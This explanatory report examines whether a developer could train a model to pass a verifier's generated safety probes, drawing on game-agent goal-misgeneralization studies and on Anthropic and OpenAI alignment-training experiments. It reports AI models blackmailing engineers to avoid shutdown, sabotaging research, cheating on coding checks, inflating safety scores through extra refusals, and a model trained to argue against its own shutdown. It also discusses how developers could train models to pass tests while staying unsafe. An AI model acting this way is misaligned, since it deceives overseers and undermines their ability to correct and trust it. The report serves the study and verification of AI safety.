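Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the river in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models. But they also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that much of the measured sameness comes from answering the same question. When two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, the pair still passed the original researchers' similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. Pairs from the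 original data passed it two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the sameness. Changing the instructions made the answers more varied.

A developer who knows which model wrote the probes can probably imitate them better, because answers from the same model tend to be more alike. Across 23 models and 13 languages, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. The verifier therefore has a reason to keep the model's name secret, but this gives only modest protection because a developer can try all the leading models.

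None of these three studies looked at safety probes, and the evidence on test cases is mixed. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes harmful-content scenarios that language models wrote while playing invented people. These scenarios were more varied than most of the eight fixed benchmarks they were compared with, which is encouraging, but a developer could use the same method. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) found that test cases written by a language model alone followed the most likely courses of events and, in a smart-home setting, left 20% of the safety-relevant functions untested. If the verifier and the developer both rely on such a model, their probes may cover the same ordinary situations and miss the same rare ones.

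Similar wording is only indirect evidence that an imitation is good enough to train on. Anthropic went beyond comparing wording and trained models on imitations of its own honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer a model an opening to misbehave. A verifier could do something similar before relying on a secret generator. Colleagues who know only the topic would write an imitation, train a small unsafe model to behave well on it, and then run that model on the real probes. If it passes, the developer could probably have trained a model to pass without any leak. This check is still needed when a classifier can easily tell the two sets apart, because a model can learn to pass the real probes from a fairly crude copy.

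## Judging what training on a generator teaches: video-game agents

Once a verifier concludes that the developer could have had the generator, the verifier has to judge what training on it would have done to the model. Researchers studied this with small game-playing agents years before anyone used generators to test chatbots. These agents take little enough compute to train from scratch dozens of times, so researchers could change one thing about the generator and see how the agent changed. They could also build levels that the generator would never make and find out where an agent stopped playing well.

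In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. It sees the screen, picks a move, and occasionally gets a reward, such as 10 points for reaching a goal. A training algorithm then makes the moves that led to rewards more likely. An agent that plays the same level repeatedly can just memorize a series of moves, so researchers use procedural generators to make new levels. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes this as an effective way to train agents that can handle a range of levels, not just the ones they practiced on. A level is like a verifier's probe, and winning it is like behaving safely.

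### How many levels prevent memorization

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to find out how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. The generator can make up to about 4.3 billion (2^32) levels.

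The agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, except for one that got a new level every time. All of them played the same amount. With 100 training levels, the agents solved 99% of the levels they had trained on but only 67% of new ones, which is item memorization. The table shows the results with more levels, in CoinRun and in a second game where the agent searches a random maze for a goal.

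| Training levels | CoinRun, familiar levels solved | CoinRun, new levels solved | Mazes, familiar levels solved | Mazes, new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The gap had almost closed by 16,000 levels in CoinRun, but this took 128,000 levels in the mazes. The design of the network also mattered. An older, simpler network still had a gap of nearly two points after training on 16,000 CoinRun levels, and it solved only 90% of new levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels. So a verifier can't treat any standard number of old probes as a safe upper limit.

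The agent with the unlimited supply played about 2 million different levels, roughly one in every 2,000 that the generator can make. It then did as well on levels it had not played as on those it had. A game designer would call this success, but if a developer trains a model on a copy of a verifier's generator, the same result means that new tests are no harder for the model than the ones it trained on.

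Cobbe and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Procgen, the 16 games described earlier. They also tried replacing the generator with a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent moved on only after finishing the current level. The agents got good at the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

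In many of the 16 games, scores on the training levels also went up once the training set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for hard ones. If safety training works similarly, a developer can train on more probes without getting worse results on the old ones.

A small gap between familiar and new levels can also mean that an agent is equally bad at both. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing every score with that of a player who presses buttons at random. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, random play averaged 3.28 on levels outside the training set. In Heist, a game about collecting keys in a maze, trained agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, compared with 3.15 for random play, so they had learned nothing that carried over. With longer training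 they reached 6.94 on familiar levels but still did no better on new ones.

Keshari also found that scores can depend heavily on how the agent turns its network's output into moves. The network gives each possible move a probability. In a game called Miner, agents that drew their moves according to these probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable move, below the 1.17 for random play. Most of Keshari's agents had far less training than those of Cobbe and colleagues, so the low scores don't overturn the older results. Language models draw their words from probabilities in much the same way, so a verifier should test a model with the settings its users will get.

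### Overfitting to the generator

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, asked whether agents that can handle a generator's levels can also handle levels made by people. They used simple versions of four games, each of which came with five human-made levels:

- In Zelda, the player finds a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies.
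- In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach the top of the screen.
- In Solarfox, the player collects gems while dodging fire from enemies.
- In Boulderdash, the player collects gems among falling boulders and then finds the exit.

The researchers studied the human-made levels before writing a generator for each game, so the generators were a serious attempt to make the same kind of level. A difficulty setting runs from 0 to 1. A generator can produce around 10^8 different levels at low difficulty and around 10^24 at high difficulty, which is too many for any agent to memorize a meaningful share of them.

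Some agents trained only at the highest difficulty. Others began at the lowest, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after every win and fell by 0.01 after every loss. Justesen and colleagues then tested the agents on the five human-made levels and on 30 hard generated levels, which they considered about as difficult. For each game, the table shows the average score from the more successful kind of training, as a share of the highest possible score.

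| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |

In Frogs, the agents won 57% of the hard generated levels and never won a human-made one. Testing them on more generated levels, however many, would not have revealed this. In Zelda and Boulderdash, the agents' scores fell by about half or more on the human-made levels. In Solarfox they fell by almost nothing, but that result comes from a single training run. On one of the five human-made Solarfox levels, the agent got only 45% of the maximum score.

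The source of the levels also seemed to matter in Zelda. Agents trained on just four of the human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while the best agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels scored 0.96 on it. This is only one test level, and both scores are poor when the maximum is 8. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a verifier can learn more from a small sample of real inputs than from a large number of generated probes.

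Justesen and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the distribution of generated levels instead of to individual levels. This is the same as learning the generator. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later argued that benchmarks made purely by procedural generation don't help researchers make progress on generalization.

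### Why a map of the levels didn't explain the results

A verifier might try to predict such failures by checking how similar the probes are to real inputs. Justesen and colleagues tried this. For each game, they generated 1,000 hard levels, added the five human-made ones, and recorded which kind of object stood in each square. They then used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data with many dimensions, to plot each level as a point in two dimensions. A clustering program grouped nearby points and marked those that belonged to no group.

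On the map, Solarfox levels formed three groups, depending on whether they had green gems, blue gems or both. The human-made levels fell into two of these groups, which fits with the agent playing them about as well as generated ones. In Frogs, one human-made level lay far from everything else because it has a river on the row where the player starts, a layout the generator can't produce.

But the other four Frogs levels lay near a group of generated levels, and the agents lost on those too. Justesen and colleagues say it isn't clear why, but they note that the generated Frogs levels split into 19 scattered groups, unlike those of any other game. Distance on the map was a poor guide to the results in the other two games as well. All five human-made Boulderdash levels were far from the generated ones, while the Zelda levels formed one group with no outliers. Yet the Zelda agents lost a slightly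 larger share of their score on the human-made levels than the Boulderdash agents did.

Reducing a whole level to two numbers discards most of the detail, so a better map might have worked. The result is still a warning for verifiers who compare probes with real inputs by text similarity, because an input can look ordinary by that measure and still contain something the model never learned to handle.

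Newer work shows that a broad generator can teach skills that carry over to human-made levels. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of small, generated physics puzzles. In each one, the agent controls motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The same rules can describe a walking robot, a pinball table or a moon landing. The agent never trained on the 74 puzzles that people had designed, but it solved most of the small ones and some of the medium-sized ones. On the large ones, it improved slowly and unevenly.

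The generator could in principle have produced any of the 74 puzzles. That clearly wasn't enough to prepare the agents for the large ones, though these were also harder, and more of the random large puzzles were impossible to solve and so useless for training. When a generator can produce anything, most of the possible situations almost never appear. A verifier who hears that a generator "covers" a situation should ask how often it comes up in 1,000 draws.

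### Passing every level for the wrong reason

The Frogs agents' failure was obvious because they died. A trained agent can also fail by playing skillfully in a new situation but pursuing a goal other than the intended one, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

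Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun. The generator always puts the coin at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same behavior. They trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The original CoinRun also had its coin at the far right. The 98% success rate on new levels therefore showed that agents could reach the end of a level they had never seen, but not whether the coin affected their behavior. Testing them on any number of additional levels from the same generator couldn't show that either.

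It is hard to say exactly what such an agent has learned. Each agent had one output that chose moves and another that predicted future reward. The predicted reward was highest at the wall where the level ends, and hardly changed when a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the agent had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. The same training had given the two outputs different goals, neither of which was the coin.

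They found similar behavior in three other games:

- In the first maze game, a mouse trained to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway.
- In the second maze game, the target was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered.
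- In the third, the agent got rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The key-collecting example is the closest to what could happen in a safety test. Collecting keys was part of doing the task well in training, so the agent's habit was reasonable but went too far. A chatbot trained on a generator full of malicious requests might similarly learn to refuse anything that mentions a weapon. It would pass the test, but it could be useless to a novelist and still help a careful attacker who avoids such words.

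### What a score means when the coin moves

Moving the coin reveals the problem only if the tester knows how often an agent that ignores the coin would get it anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin 59.13% of the time. Without a comparison, a tester might conclude that the agent usually goes for the coin and sometimes misses.

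Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a simple program that takes no input from the screen and randomly switches between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. This program got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in its path. They think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

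Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. Their agent's rewards hardly changed, which suggests that it had been bumping into coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues had also tried invisible coins and found that their agents missed somewhat fewer coins than this comparison predicted. The studies measured chance differently, so it isn't clear exactly how much the coin influenced the agents, but both found that the agents mostly ignored it.

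A safety test needs a similar comparison. If a model that ignores safety would behave acceptably on 55% of a new set of probes, a score of 59% is only slightly better than that baseline.

### How many exceptions it takes to correct the goal

Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agents then went for coins anywhere in the level.

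This is encouraging for honest developers, because it means a generator doesn't have to cover every case. But the same approach worked less well in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around the corner of the maze, and the mouse kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

Later work has shown that 2% isn't a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the easier one. With ordinary training, that share had to be about 1% in a game with cheese on a dish, and about 10% in a game with cheese in the corner and in one with keys and chests.

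They also proved that a small share can fail. Let α be the share of training levels on which the two goals lead to different behavior, and suppose the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal, as happened in the experiments.

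The same share also determines whether a test is likely to reveal the agent's wrong goal. Suppose 1% of a generator's levels have the coin out of place, and an agent that ignores the coin still hits it on 59% of those. The agent then fails about 0.4% of all levels because of its wrong goal, and the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 new levels is about 98%. If only one level in 100,000 has the coin out of place, that chance falls to about 0.4%.

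Counting failures might not be enough even in the first case. The best CoinRun agents fail about 2% of new levels, so the verifier would see around 20 ordinary failures and four in which the agent runs past the coin. Someone could tell the two kinds apart by looking at each failure, but probably not from the total alone.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents can learn from rarer exceptions when they train more often on levels where their reward falls furthest short of the best possible. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible reward for each level exactly, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. A similar version that had to estimate the best reward from past attempts did worse than ordinary training in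 the game with keys and chests.

The search can find levels that separate the two goals only if the generator produces them or the search can create them itself. A verifier who looks for failures by searching through a generator's probes has the same limitation.

### What a generator leaves out and what it never varies

The Frogs and CoinRun agents point to two different things to check. One is what the generator can't produce, such as a river on the starting row. A verifier can find these gaps by looking through real inputs for ones the generator would never make. This requires examples of real use, but no theory about what the model has learned.

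It is also useful to check which features never change across the generator's probes, or always change together, because a model can rely on any of them instead of on what the tester meant to measure. In CoinRun, the coin, the wall, and the platforms in the middle were all in the training levels, and the test only combined them in a new way. A verifier who went through a list of everything in the training levels would have found nothing missing.

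Such a feature, like the length of a game, can be easy to overlook because it isn't part of the content. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. Agents trained on games of 25 moves learned to focus on shields, since monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 moves, they tended to destroy all the monsters and then keep collecting shields they no longer needed instead of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 moves didn't have this problem. A verifier whose probes are all short conversations should worry about how a model behaves late in a long one.

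No one knows how often training goes wrong in this way. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to show the problem, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. But some turned up by accident. One agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner went in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did much worse than random play, even though it could see its own penalties. Shah and colleagues also mention a program for spotting skin cancer that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

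The concern still applies to today's much more capable agents. The organizers of ARC, the puzzle competition, have moved on to small games whose rules the player has to discover. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of these games are public and 110 are held back for testing. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that all 25 public games can be won by unintelligent means, such as repeating a single action. Strong agents may not win that way, but a win alone can't rule it out.

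Some agents now score close to the maximum on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) says this shows only that the public set has become too easy, and that results on the private games are unknown. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the organizers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and left some of the private games' mechanics out of the public set. That is a sensible response to both problems above. But the games are a fixed collection, so they don't test what happens when an agent trains on a generator.

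### How a deliberate developer changes the picture

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin so that agents could learn something other than reaching it, but they never rewarded an agent for ignoring it. Their agents learned one behavior, running to the right, and used it in both training and testing, so moving the coin was enough to reveal it. A model whose developer wants it to pass while staying unsafe would need two kinds of behavior and some way of choosing between them. It might choose based on several features at once, so changing one might not bring out the unsafe behavior.

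Accidental gaps also tend to be where a verifier would look. The agents picked up goals that were easier to learn than the intended one, like a direction, a corner or a color. Someone who knows the generator well can list such shortcuts and test for each one. A dishonest developer has no reason to stick to obvious shortcuts, and can avoid whatever the verifier is known to vary.

The remedy doesn't transfer to safety tests either. Putting 2% of the coins in random places worked because the people training the agents wanted them to get the coin and rewarded them for reaching it wherever it was. A verifier controls only the test and can't decide what the developer rewards. Adding exceptions to a generator would expose an agent that hadn't trained on them, but a developer who gets the new version can train on the exceptions too.

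Agents trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in the level. If safe behavior spreads in the same way, training a model on a varied generator could make it safer in situations the generator never produces, even if the developer doesn't want that. A dishonest developer would then have to do something extra to keep the unsafe behavior, and check that it had survived.

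How far this spreading goes may differ for language models. The game agents started as random networks and learned only from their levels. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, including many descriptions of how people test AI systems, before any safety training begins.

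## Judging what training on a generator teaches: language models

A language model has already learned a lot about good behavior from internet text. Training it on a few thousand good examples might therefore be enough to make it behave well in general, or it might only teach the model how to act in situations that resemble the examples. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have seen both outcomes. They were trying to make their models safe, so their results suggest what a verifier can expect when a developer trains on test-like cases in good faith.

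### Training on imitations of the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of Claude. The researchers measured progress with three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

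The researchers began by training on imitations of the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios like the honeypots, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. The researchers collected responses to these scenarios, kept about 10,000 in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples.) Although these examples closely resembled the test, the misbehavior rate fell only to 15%.

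Many of these responses ignored the chance to misbehave, so Kutasov and colleagues generated new ones with an extra paragraph in the model's instructions. The best version of that paragraph asked the model to admit uncertainty, to object openly to rules it found unjust, and to leave the final decision to humans. They removed the paragraph before training Sonnet 4 on the improved responses. In one response, an AI concludes that changing its own performance data would be falsifying records, and decides to complain through proper channels instead. Training on such responses cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

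The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Its last row covers a different kind of data, which the next part describes.

| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 22% |
| Generated honeypots, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Generated honeypots, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
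| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

A verifier who ran 1,000 such honeypots before and after the training would have seen failures drop from about 220 to about 10. But training on generated honeypots didn't reduce misbehavior on Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations and weren't part of the training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the model's misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what the developer intends) and makes the rest harder to detect.

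Something similar seems to have happened in a released model. Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on these generated honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the test is close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues find that in situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic also changed other parts of its safety training between these models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the honeypots.

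Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train on exactly the cases that matter when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). Similarly, if an agreement bans one specific behavior and the generator covers nearly every form of it, training on the generator is close to what the verifier wants. But if the probes sample a much wider question, such as whether the model would ever act against its operators, a pass after such training is much weaker evidence.

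### Training on cases unlike the test

The advice data in the table's last row hardly resembles the honeypots. In these conversations, a user asks for help with an ethical dilemma they face, so the AI never has to act on one itself. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and asks how far automated defenses should go without human approval. The AI declines to choose a threshold by itself, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

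A model trained on three million tokens of such conversations did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. It also did better than both honeypot-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated audits. A verifier with only the three honeypots could not have told the two approaches apart, even though one had produced a safer model.

OpenAI has found that training can carry over between even less similar subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with equal computing power. For one of them, they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded good conduct such as honesty and caution. They then gave both models 19 safety tests unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of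 them, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher.

The improvements extended to programming. On coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, a model can pass the automatic checks only by cheating. On a scale where 1 means no cheating, the health-trained model scored 0.400 and the other model scored 0.136. That is a large improvement for a model whose only extra training was on health conversations, but it still cheated a lot.

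Some training data doesn't help at all on realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on internet text and its later training on tasks. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems choose the good option, a second on documents in which they choose the bad option, and a third on neither. All three then got the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

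On multiple-choice questions about the same kind of fictional scenario, the three copies scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions based on a textbook about AI safety. On more realistic chat tests, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly did about equally well. On agent tasks, the average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly. A verifier who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the good documents had an effect that hardly showed up on the other tests.

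On one of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about fictional AI systems that behaved badly did better than the copy trained on documents about ones that behaved well. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model.

Anthropic had more success with documents. Kutasov and colleagues used texts about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and stories about AI systems that behave well. These cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail. This result may conflict less with OpenAI's than it seems to, because blackmail was also one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's documents made a substantial difference.

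The studies also differ in ways that could matter. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic found that its documents and its later safety training reinforced each other. Anthropic's documents discussed principles at length, while OpenAI's were about choices in a set of similar scenarios. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, they can't show which difference mattered most.

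### Training on several tests instead of one

Part of the blackmail problem came from safety training that was too narrow. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behavior used ordinary chats without software tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but Claude 4 still misbehaved in scenarios where it acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues think the model hadn't learned how to behave in those scenarios, so it fell back on what it had learned from internet text about AI systems in dramatic stories. This fits their finding that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

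A verifier whose probes are all chats should therefore expect to learn little about agent tasks, even from an honest developer. Fairly superficial variety can help, though. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to their chat-based training and varied the standing instructions more. The tools were never useful for the task and the users' requests stayed the same, yet results on the honeypots improved slightly but significantly faster than with the plain chats.

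The clearest evidence on breadth comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the safety training. They worked on ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion instead of sticking to the truth). Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, got the model's scores, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

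For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a model closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by raising the score on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

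The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task measures success. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark, hidden from the agents. The best methods usually improved results in conversations with Petri's auditor as well, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to work on, the gains didn't carry over.

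The two projects aimed for different amounts of carryover, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's experience with honeypots. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues withheld from training also tested deception, and their audits looked for the behavior that the training had targeted. Kutasov and colleagues wanted training on honeypots to improve conduct in general. A fix could work on every available test of deception without reducing sabotage.

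For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues also chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the withheld benchmark. This is good practice for anyone who wants a safe model, but a developer who cares only about passing has no reason to do it.

Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in ten of those they built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten reached the top three for its failure. This is only weak evidence that copying a test's format doesn't work, because only about 2% of all attempts could reach the top three, so ten honest attempts would probably have missed it too.

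Another part of the project is more worrying for a verifier who plans to use Petri. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the Petri results of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training sets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri was both the target and the measure, so the 65% doesn't show how the model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as only a proxy for misbehavior in real use. The experiment does show that a developer with access to Petri could train for it in less than three days.

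Jagadeesh and colleagues tested breadth on a larger scale. Their main dataset came from a generator much like a verifier's. A language model was given a description of one of 15 good traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and one of 12 subjects, such as law or engineering, and wrote a difficult conversation and criteria for grading the response. As in the health experiment, this data replaced 5% of the usual training.

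The trained model's score on new conversations from this generator rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other safety and health tests, significantly so on 30, and did significantly worse on three. The average gain on the 53 tests was 9.1 points, less than half the gain on the generator's conversations. So the training had a broad effect, but a verifier who used only this generator would have overestimated it.

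Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared how a range of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, rank on different safety tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. That is higher than chance would produce, and they see it as a sign that some common tendencies affect many tests. But the correlation is low enough that a verifier can usually learn little about a model's rank on one safety test from its rank on another.

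### How the developer uses the probes

A generator gives a developer situations to train on, but the developer still has to decide which responses to imitate or reward. That decision explains much of the difference between these results. Training on imitation honeypots that showed only good behavior cut misbehavior to 15%, while training on similar ones that included ethical reasoning cut it to 3%. The advice conversations depended even more on good answers. Claude normally revised each answer to fit the constitution better, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of 1%. Without the revised answers, choosing situations far from the test would have achieved very little.

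OpenAI found the same when it changed the rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten safety and health tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. A verifier therefore can't infer what a model learned from the fact that its developer trained it on a generator, because training on the same probes can make a model safer or leave it no safer.

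A small experiment gives some idea of why reasons help. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its final answers to math problems in a box, then tested whether it also did this for other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. With examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its non-math answers. When every training answer began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

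The examples alone fit both "box the answers to math problems" and "box every answer", and the added sentence made clear which was meant. A set of honeypots is ambiguous in the same way. An AI that refuses to blackmail anyone in 10,000 stories might have learned not to harm people, or just not to misbehave in that kind of story.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the rate still rose to 62.5% with a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes and said only that the question came from a larger set. De la Fuente and Conmy don't know why. Other neutral sentences helped less.

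Training answers that give reasons can also spread bad behavior. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against its own shutdown and tested it on 36 scenarios from Petri Bloom. It argued most strongly when its training answers had explained why its continued operation mattered. So a verifier who sees some of a developer's training data shouldn't treat long explanations as a good sign without reading what they argue for.

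### Whether the improvement reaches real use and lasts

A model could improve on dozens of tests because it got better at recognizing tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 16 of their 53 tests, which used real user traffic. The model trained on good traits did better on 14 of the 16, and its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. Since the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5, roughly three times as much.

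That difference doesn't prove that the model recognized the tests, because the two groups measured different things and one may have had more room for improvement than the other. The gain on real traffic is good evidence that some of the improvement was genuine. But a verifier who used only the artificial tests would have expected a much larger gain on real traffic than actually appeared.

The trained model also refused more often, which can improve a safety score without better judgment. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The extra refusals explain only part of the improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused.

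Good behavior can also disappear after the test. De la Fuente and Conmy took a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to avoid harmful behavior in agent scenarios and fine-tuned it on harmless, unrelated examples. This could erase the safe behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact. Because this can happen by accident, a verifier can't assume that a pass still applies after further training, even if the new data looks harmless.

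Broad safety training may be harder to undo. Jagadeesh and colleagues took two models, one of which had been trained on good traits, fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice, and then tested them for general misbehavior. The score of the model trained on good traits fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comparison model's fell by 0.36. This matters for a dishonest developer, who would have to keep a model unsafe outside the test while training it to look safe inside. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the good traits.

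### How varied training can teach a model to please the grader

More variety in training has mostly looked like an advantage so far, but there is a theoretical reason to expect a drawback when training rewards results. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task with a fixed amount of computing power. A habit that helps with only one kind of task earns a reward in about 1% of the training. Working out what the grader rewards and doing it, which researchers call reward-seeking, can earn a reward in all of it. The advantage of reward-seeking over narrower habits therefore grows as the tasks become more varied.

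*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common. Measuring these pressures lets researchers test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about how training changes a model's traits.

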